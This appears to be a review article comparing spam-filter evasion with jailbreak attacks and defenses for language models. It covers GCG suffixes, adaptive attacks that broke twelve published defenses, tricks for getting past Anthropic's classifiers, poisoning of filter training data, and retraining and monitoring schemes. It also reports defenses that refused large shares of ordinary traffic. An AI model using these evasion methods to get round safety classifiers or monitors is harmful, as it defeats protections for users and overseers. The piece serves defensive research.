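The 500 rounds took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. Full GCG searches for 4,000 attacks would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

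GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% against two Llama 2 chat models, the next most resistant. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on a test of conversational ability, while a similar model without this training scored 6.5. R2D2 reduced the success of every attack in the comparison, but it helped less against attacks that don't resemble GCG, such as TAP, which still succeeded 61% of the time.

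The 5.9% figure may also make the defense look stronger against suffixes than it is. GCG never reached a low loss on the trained model, which could mean that few working suffixes exist or that GCG can't find them. A random search over tokens would be a harder test.

### Short suffixes in training, long ones in the attack

Longer suffixes generally make stronger attacks, but they also take longer to find, which makes training on them expensive. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied whether a developer can train on short ones instead. They proved an upper limit on the error of a simplified model, in which the part that depends on suffix length grows with

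√(length in the attack) ÷ length in training.

If an attacker makes suffixes four times as long, the developer only has to double the length used in training to keep this ratio the same. The formula doesn't give the training length needed to begin with. The simplified model is also very different from a chatbot, since it has a single layer and predicts numbers from a list of examples, some of which the attacker has altered.

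Fu and colleagues then trained five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of up to 120. When the attack was also GCG, the success rate rose with the ratio on every model, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of 120-token suffixes by at least 30%. That training took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

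The ratio predicted success less reliably for other suffix attacks. For two of them, it was predictive on only some models. Two others almost always failed after the training, so there were few successes to predict.

They also tried two attacks that don't use suffixes: PAIR, which rewrites the request, and DeepInception, which wraps it in layers of fiction. The table gives each attack's success rate by the length of the suffixes used in training.

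| Suffix length in training | PAIR on Vicuna (%) | PAIR on Qwen 2.5 (%) | DeepInception on Vicuna (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 84 | 71 | 76 |
| 5 tokens | 53 | 20 | 39 |
| 10 tokens | 48 | 17 | 15 |
| 20 tokens | 42 | 25 | 0 |
| 50 tokens | 55 | 26 | 0 |

Training on gibberish suffixes stopped DeepInception entirely, so the models learned something broader than how to recognize GCG suffixes. But making the training suffixes longer didn't improve the defense against PAIR, which still broke Vicuna about half the time. The spam experiments never tested a filter on a kind of change it wasn't built to expect, so they gave no indication that a defense might partly work against other kinds of attack.

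### Attackers who know the defense

Circuit breakers, a well-known defense from 2024, use training to disrupt the activations that lead a model to harmful output, so in principle the attacker's phrasing shouldn't matter. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported breaking the defense on 100% of requests.

It was one of 12 defenses they attacked, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They used four kinds of attack, all of which propose candidates, score them and improve the best:

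- **Gradients.** This is GCG's approach.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model writes attacks, and training rewards it for those that come closest to working.
- **Search.** A language model makes variations on the most promising attacks, and an evolutionary algorithm selects among them.
- **People.** More than 500 people took part in an online competition.

For each defense, the researchers chose the automated attack they thought most likely to work.

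| Defense | Approach | Automated attack | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Added instructions | Search | above 95 |
| RPO | Optimized instructions | Reinforcement learning | 98 |
| Circuit breakers | Training | Reinforcement learning | 100 |
| StruQ | Training | Reinforcement learning | 100 |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Search | 96 |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detector | Search | above 90 |
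| PIGuard | Separate detector | Search | 71 |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test | Reinforcement learning | 100 |
| MELON | Hidden test | Search | 95 |

The tests of RPO and circuit breakers concerned jailbreaks, while the others concerned prompt injection. Each test followed the defense's original setup, so the rates aren't comparable.

Tests of MELON provide a rare measurement of what worried Lowd and Meek. MELON runs the model a second time with a different, harmless request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions, since those must have come from the hidden instructions. Giving the attacker full knowledge of the second run raised the search's success rate from 76% to 95%, but the defense was already weak against an attacker who didn't know about it.

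Gradient-based attacks succeeded 96% of the time against RPO, but Nasr and colleagues generally consider gradients unreliable on text, because a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. A low success rate for GCG is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe. The successful attacks they published are mostly readable sentences that use, for example, a fictional framing or an invented company policy, and a defense that stops every suffix an attacker finds can still fail against them.

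They blame the failure of the trained defenses on training with fixed sets of attacks. They argue that image models became meaningfully robust only when developers optimized new attacks throughout training, and then only against the kind of attack used in training. R2D2, which was not among the 12 defenses, optimizes its attacks during training, so they would expect it to be weak against a different kind of attack such as TAP, as it was.

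People did better than the algorithms. On a selection of the tests, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while for each test, at least one person in the competition succeeded. This somewhat favors people, because it compares one program with hundreds of participants combined.

### Classifiers around the model

Anthropic has put most of its published effort into separate classifiers that check the conversation, rather than into making the model itself refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the reply as the model writes it. They used a language model to generate training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, then translated and paraphrased the examples and combined them with known jailbreaks. These classifiers therefore also learn from expected attacks.

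Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours on serious attempts (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

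But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any commercial product. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. It blocked 95% of automated attacks in a test, compared with 14% for the model alone. The red teamers had not attacked the later version, so the evidence of robustness against people and the evidence of low overhead came from different systems.

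Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in the older design. An attacker could scatter pieces of a harmful request through a longer text so that the input classifier missed it, or have the model answer in code words that looked harmless to a classifier that saw only the reply. Both tricks also impair the model's performance. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions without them, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that combined them. These relative drops in accuracy, known as the jailbreak tax, are about 56% and 34%.

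The solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the request and reply together. Two later changes reduced the compute it needed. First, a smaller classifier screened the traffic, and then a linear probe replaced that smaller classifier. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

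| System | Red-team queries | Serious jailbreaks | Computation (older design = 100) | Traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier first | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Linear probe first | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The new architecture uses much less computation. The improvement in robustness is less certain, because the counts are small. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce between three and four serious jailbreaks on average, but about 12% of the time there would be one or none by chance. The systems also protected different models, and the bounty rules changed. The paper compares its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but its own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new architecture accounts for little of that fall.

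Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and none found a method that answered all eight questions in at least half the detail. Experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the version with the small classifier, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Davies and colleagues' automated search also got past classifiers that Anthropic had deployed.

The probe is again a linear filter, but it is applied to the protected model's activations. At each token, it computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares a running average of these sums with a threshold. This adds almost no computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Only about 5.5% of traffic scores high enough to go on to the full classifier, and the decision on that traffic depends on both the probe and the classifier.

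An attack that fools the probe therefore never reaches the full classifier. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) had this problem with a much weaker screen in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. They removed the screen because it cleared 116 of 300 harmful prompts, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Anthropic's probe is harder to attack than a spam filter with known word weights, because users can't see the activations or the score.

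### The case for defenses that attackers can beat

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defense was to break. This is the right way to find out whether a defense can fail, but it reveals little about how many attackers will break it. In Dalvi's game, for example, a spammer gives up once a disguise costs more than it earns. Nasr and colleagues call detectors useful, if limited, because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

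Sharma and colleagues argue more specifically that someone who wants to produce a weapon needs correct answers to a long series of questions. If the process has ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the attacker will get all ten only 0.6% of the time. A defense that fails on most individual questions could therefore still stop most attempts to complete the process. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker gets one try at each. With a universal jailbreak, the steps are not independent, which is why the bounty program concentrated on universal jailbreaks.

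A defense that stops most of a fixed set of attacks can fail much more often when the attacker can retry. Bayoumi and colleagues built a defense, meant to make attacks take more effort, that adds instructions to every prompt and has the model review its own reply. On a small Qwen model, it reduced the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from 34% to 9.7%. When the attacker could make ten attempts at each request, the success rate was 45% with the defense and 74.3% without it. Most of the increase came from the repeated attempts rather than from the attacker reading the replies. The defense also raised refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous from 9.6% to 19.6%.

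Rando and colleagues accept that layered defenses protect users in practice, but worry that complicated, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test, and that progress against typical attacks can hide a lack of progress against the worst ones. How much that matters depends on how much harm a single failure does. A spam filter that misses 93 of 481 spam messages is good because each one does little harm, but a classifier that lets one person in a thousand obtain a working recipe for a pathogen may not be good enough.

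Recent models are hard to break but not consistently harder with each release. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models with TAP and a persuasion-based attack. The attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on its successor, Fable 5.1. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies.

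## Retraining after new attacks appear

The only effective response to good word attacks that Lowd and Meek found was also the simplest, which was to retrain the filter often on recent mail. After retraining, the words that spammers overuse no longer make a message look legitimate. A word that occurs in 5% of legitimate mail and 1% of spam has a naive Bayes weight of about −1.6. Once spammers have put it in 10% of spam, retraining raises its weight to about +0.7, and adding it makes a message look more like spam.

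### The 2005 experiment

Lowd and Meek split their 10,000 test messages in half. They padded each spam message in the first half with random words from a list of 1,000 that the First-N or Best-N attack had found. They stopped as soon as the message got past the filter, and if 100 words weren't enough, they kept the original message. They added this half, including its unaltered legitimate mail, to the 500,000 training messages and retrained the filters. They also included up to 100 copies of each new message to give it more weight. They used the second half as the test set.

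The table shows how much less spam each filter blocked under attack than the original filter blocked with no attack. A negative number means the filter under attack blocked more.

| Filter | Attack | Loss before retraining (%) | Loss after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | First-N | 62.5 | −0.02 |
| Naive Bayes | Best-N | 87.2 | −1.4 |
| Maximum entropy | First-N | 99.8 | −0.3 |
| Maximum entropy | Best-N | 99.9 | 0.15 |

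Retraining undid almost all of the damage, even for the maximum entropy filter, which had let nearly everything through. It didn't make the filters worse at catching ordinary spam either.

The result is slightly optimistic because Lowd and Meek chose the number of copies that worked best on the test data. A more serious problem is that the spammer in this experiment never responds to the retraining. The padding in the test came from the lists that had worked on the original filters, and Lowd and Meek report no new attack on the retrained ones. A retrained linear filter still has good words that a spammer could look for, and finding a First-N list had taken only 3,000 to 4,000 test messages. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists.

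A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. If a spammer starts looking for new words only when the old ones fail, then

share of time the attack works = time to patch ÷ (time to patch + time to find a new attack),

where the time to patch runs from the first use of the attack. If patching takes two days and finding a new list takes eight, the attack works 20% of the time. If the times are the other way round, it works 80% of the time. A spammer who keeps a spare list does better still. Retraining a naive Bayes filter on one list hardly changes the weights of other words, so the spare list will probably still work when the first one fails.

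### Good words that become good again

Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter's operator respond to each other over repeated rounds. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's verdicts and worked out which words to add to evade that model. The operator responded with an adversary-aware filter built on the same model. The new spam and the filter's verdicts on it became the training data for the next round.

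The game never settled. The operator's average payoff alternated between two values because the spammer kept returning to words he had abandoned. In an invented example, word groups A ("syntax", "grammar") and B ("abstract", "workshop") each occur in 5% of legitimate mail and 1% of ordinary spam. The spammer adds whichever group currently works to about half of his messages, and the filter learns only from the latest round.

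| Round | Spammer adds | Spam with A (%) | Spam with B (%) | New weight of A | New weight of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 1 | 1 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| 1 | A | 50 | 1 | +2.3 | −1.6 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 50 | −1.6 | +2.3 |
| 3 | A | 50 | 1 | +2.3 | −1.6 |

Each retraining prepares the filter for the previous attack. When the spammer switches from A to B, A disappears from spam, so the next retraining makes the filter treat A as a sign of legitimate mail again.

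The cycle depends on the filter forgetting earlier rounds. If it learned equally from rounds 1 and 2, each group would have occurred in about 25% of spam. Both would have weights of about +1.6, and the spammer would need a third group. Even with equal learning, if the spammer uses A once and never again, A's average rate in spam falls below 5% after 13 rounds, and its words become good words again. The operator can delay this by giving old attacks extra weight, much as Lowd and Meek did with their copies.

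### Filters that need less retraining

*A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) aims to build a filter that can resist good words it has never seen in spam. The filter splits each message into parts and blocks the message if any part looks like spam. The best version sorts the words into spammy, neutral and legitimate-looking groups and classifies each group separately. Added good words end up in the legitimate-looking group, where they can't cancel out the spammy words.

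They put 36,674 messages in date order, divided them into 11 batches, and trained on each batch before testing on the next. They padded half of the test spam with up to 500 good words. The table shows the percentage of all spam that each filter caught, with the threshold set so that 90% of what it blocked was spam.

| Filter | No added words | 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Splits by type of word | 96.3 | 92.7 |
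| Splits the message in half | 97.2 | 67.3 |
| Logistic regression (maximum entropy) | 98.6 | 56.7 |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4 | 50.0 |

Only half of the spam had padding, so a result of 50% suggests that naive Bayes missed nearly every padded message. Splitting each message in half helps when the padding is all at one end, but the splitting filter's result fell to 50.6% when the good words were spread through the text.

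Retraining helped the ordinary filters. When Jorgensen and colleagues put ten good words in half of the training spam, logistic regression caught about a third more spam under the 500-word attack. They point out that this works only if later spam contains the same words, which it did here because all the padding came from one list of 1,000 words. The same limitation applies to the 2005 experiment. Jorgensen and colleagues' own filter didn't need retraining on padded spam, but it caught only 74% of spam when they gave the spammer the training data and added every good word the filter used to every spam message. They considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes.

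### When spammers stopped using words

Biggio and Roli describe how spammers in 2005 began evading text filters by putting the message in an attached image. Retraining on words could not help, because a word-based filter had no words to score. By 2006 and 2007, image spam was so common that filter developers began matching images against known examples and using software to read the text in them. Spammers then added visual noise to the images, much as websites distort letters to keep out bots. Developers responded with classifiers trained on the images' visual features. Image spam later declined, but spammers moved on to other tricks.

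Retraining updates how a filter uses its existing features, but catching image spam required new ones. A language model's safeguards have an advantage because they can usually process any text that the model can. But someone whose suffix stops working can change tactics more easily than a spammer could, for example by switching to the readable prompts that Nasr and colleagues used to break most defenses.

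### Spoiling the filter's training data

Retraining also gives attackers a way to change the filter itself. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) studied an organization that regularly retrains the SpamBayes filter on the mail it receives. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary English words so that the filter will be trained on them as spam. This raises the words' spam scores, and the filter starts blocking legitimate mail that contains them. The attack doesn't require anyone to mislabel mail, because the attacker's messages really are spam.

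The researchers added 101 of these messages to a training set of 10,000, so the attacker controlled about 1% of the mail. When each message contained the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Most users would turn off a filter that did this, and all the spam would then get through. The length of these messages makes the attack less subtle, though. When they made up 2% of the mail, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages combined.

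A more targeted version blocks a particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses some of the words the bid will contain and sends spam that includes them. With 300 attack messages and 30% of the words guessed correctly, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targeted messages.

Nelson and colleagues also tested two defenses. The first trains a small filter with and without each new message and rejects the message if it makes the filter clearly worse on a set of known mail. In a small test, this caught every message stuffed with dictionary words and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the targeted attack because that attack harms only a message that hasn't arrived yet. The second defense recalculates the thresholds after each retraining. It kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but the filter then marked almost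 all spam as "unsure".

A safeguard that learns from the prompts it flags could have the same weakness. If someone sent it many harmful requests full of nursing terms, it might start refusing nurses.

### Learning from a single jailbreak

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested retraining on language models. They assumed that attackers would break any fixed defense and asked how quickly a provider could block a new kind of jailbreak after seeing a few examples. Their best method retrains Llama Guard 2, which screens the prompts:

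1. Collect between one and 25 successful examples of each of six kinds of jailbreak.
2. Have a language model write 1,000 variations on each kind, covering other harmful requests.
3. Retrain the classifier on these and on harmless prompts, then set its threshold so that the system refuses about as often as before.

With one example of each kind of attack, retraining reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%, averaged over three models. The reduction was 93.6% on altered versions that the classifier hadn't seen. For instance, one altered version used Morse code instead of a Caesar cipher to encode the request.

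The variations account for much of this. When Peng and colleagues repeated the observed examples instead of varying them, as Lowd and Meek had done with their padded spam, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time across both test sets, compared with about 1.3% with the variations. In another method, a language model wrote search patterns to match the attacks. After one example, this method cut the success of familiar attacks by a factor of more than 15, but it did much worse on the altered versions.

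Retraining therefore generalizes better here than it did for Jorgensen and colleagues, whose ordinary filters benefited only when later attacks reused the same words. But the unfamiliar attacks closely resembled the familiar ones, and none of the six kinds was an optimized suffix. As in 2005, nobody mounted a new attack on the retrained filter, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method might find ways around it. They also warn against relying on it when a single harmful answer could do great damage, since a provider can respond only after an attack has succeeded.

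### How long a patch takes

Many guard models don't get this kind of regular retraining. *DARWIN* (2026) lists six well-known families, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, and says that they stay the same after deployment. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an exception in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. Sangfor, a Chinese company that coauthored the study, uses a small classifier to screen its customers' chatbots, and a largely automated system has updated the classifier since April 2026.

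An update takes about 16 hours. The company's staff spend two hours confirming a new threat and preparing examples, language models take about five to write some 4,000 training examples, and checking and training take another nine. Some updates need a second stage of training, which adds eight hours. Staff used to take 40 to 90 hours per threat and could handle only three or four a month. From April to June, the new system dealt with 14 of 15 threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that wrote the examples were weak in that language.

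These times leave out the period before anyone notices an attack. The system needs at least 30 examples of a new jailbreak technique to begin, and collecting them could easily take longer than the update.

Ming and colleagues followed the classifier through six updates, each aimed at a different threat. Three threats were new ways of disguising a request, and three were subjects the classifier had not covered. The table gives its F1 score, out of 100, on each threat in the order of the updates.

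| Threat | Original classifier | Just before its own update | Just after | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Territorial misinformation | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

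As with image spam, but on a smaller scale, updating the classifier for one threat did little to help it against the next. Five updates for earlier threats together raised its score on requests disguised with mathematical symbols by only 11 points, and the update for that threat then raised it by another 28.

However, unlike Dalvi and colleagues' filter, the classifier continued to protect against old threats, because each new version starts from the same base model and trains on the examples saved from every earlier update. The training set therefore keeps growing, although the system discards 30% to 50% of each new batch.

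A retrained classifier also has to avoid blocking harmless text that resembles an attack. The original classifier wrongly blocked 67% of harmless role-play prompts. Half of the new training examples were therefore harmless, including some in the same style as the attacks, and the updated classifier wrongly blocked less than 2%.

None of the six threats was an optimized suffix, and Ming and colleagues don't report anyone trying to break each new version of the classifier. The longer of Hofer and colleagues' GCG runs took about 22 hours, so an attacker with a copy of the classifier might find a new string about as quickly as Sangfor can retrain. Without a copy, the attacker would have to rely on transfer or test queries.

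### Old models and new ones

A company that hosts its own model can update the safeguards for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can't, because anyone who has downloaded it can keep using the old version. A suffix that works on a downloaded copy of Llama 2 will keep working on that copy even if the developer releases a more resistant model, so the time to patch in the formula above is infinite. Spam filtering didn't have this problem because the recipient's side chose which version of the filter to run. Attackers can also use old open models as surrogates for attacks on newer ones.

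A new model may also be vulnerable to old attacks if the developer trains it from scratch without examples of past jailbreaks. A separate classifier reduces this risk because the developer can put the same one in front of the new model. But updating the classifier can weaken its protection against earlier attacks. The score of Ming and colleagues' classifier on a published attack that uses classical Chinese fell from 97.3 after the third update to 93.1 after the fifth. Their system can release a new version as long as its score on each earlier threat has fallen by no more than five points.

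### Who reports a jailbreak

Retraining requires someone to identify the attacks. Lowd and Meek had labels from Hotmail users, and spammers could do little to prevent this labeling because they had to send their messages to the people who might report them. With a jailbreak, usually only the attacker sees the answer, and the attacker has no reason to report it.

Providers therefore have to find examples elsewhere. Sangfor gets them from customers, its own testers, research papers and online forums. Forums are a noisy source. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) checked 2,674 supposed jailbreaks from a public collection and found that only about a third were usable general-purpose jailbreaks. A bounty, such as the $15,000 Anthropic offered, is in effect a payment for labels, and it works on people who would rather have the money than keep the jailbreak secret.

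Another option is to let the filter label its own training data. Piet and colleagues tested this on about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from 2023. They trained a filter on one month of labeled prompts, then had it label each week's new prompts and retrained it on those labels. With one false alarm per thousand harmless prompts, it caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks. Retraining on human labels gave the same result, while the filter caught 95.8% without retraining.

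This worked because the jailbreaks, all written by people, changed slowly. But when the detector started with only one week of labeled data and a looser threshold, retraining it on its own predictions left it slightly worse than not retraining it, at 97.5% compared with 98%. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. Dalvi and colleagues had objected to this sort of approach in 2004, because methods that track gradual change don't account for attackers who respond to the filter.

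When Piet and colleagues tested the detector on 1,200 prompts with GCG suffixes, it caught only 12%, because the optimized suffixes were too different from anything in its training data. If those prompts had arrived in ordinary traffic, the detector would have labeled the other 88% harmless and then trained on those labels.

A provider can instead look for prompts that are unlike its training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu et al., 2025) describes a classifier that flags unfamiliar prompts and retrains on them. It flagged new jailbreaks with an F1 score of 96 and typically needed only two rounds of updates to reach its best defense against a new attack. Ming and colleagues found that it did less well on Sangfor's threats, flagging 20% to 60% of the examples for four of them and none for the two kinds of misinformation, which look like ordinary text. GCG's gibberish should be easier to flag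 than misinformation, but a fluent suffix might not be.

Sangfor uses a similar novelty test to find subjects that its classifier doesn't cover, but a person has to confirm each threat before the system retrains. Ming and colleagues kept the human check partly to make it harder for attackers to corrupt the training data.

Piet and colleagues had more success detecting suffixes with a monitor that tests what a prompt does. When a model gives a harmful answer, the monitor swaps the request in the prompt for each of ten other harmful requests and runs the ten new prompts. It flags the original prompt if the new answers cover at least five kinds of harm. Among the GCG prompts that had produced harmful answers, the monitor caught 79% and the self-trained detector caught 14%.

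The monitor relies on these suffixes working on many different requests, so it would probably miss a suffix that works on only one. It also flags about 1% of harmless prompts, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to send possible new attacks to human analysts, not to retrain the detector automatically.
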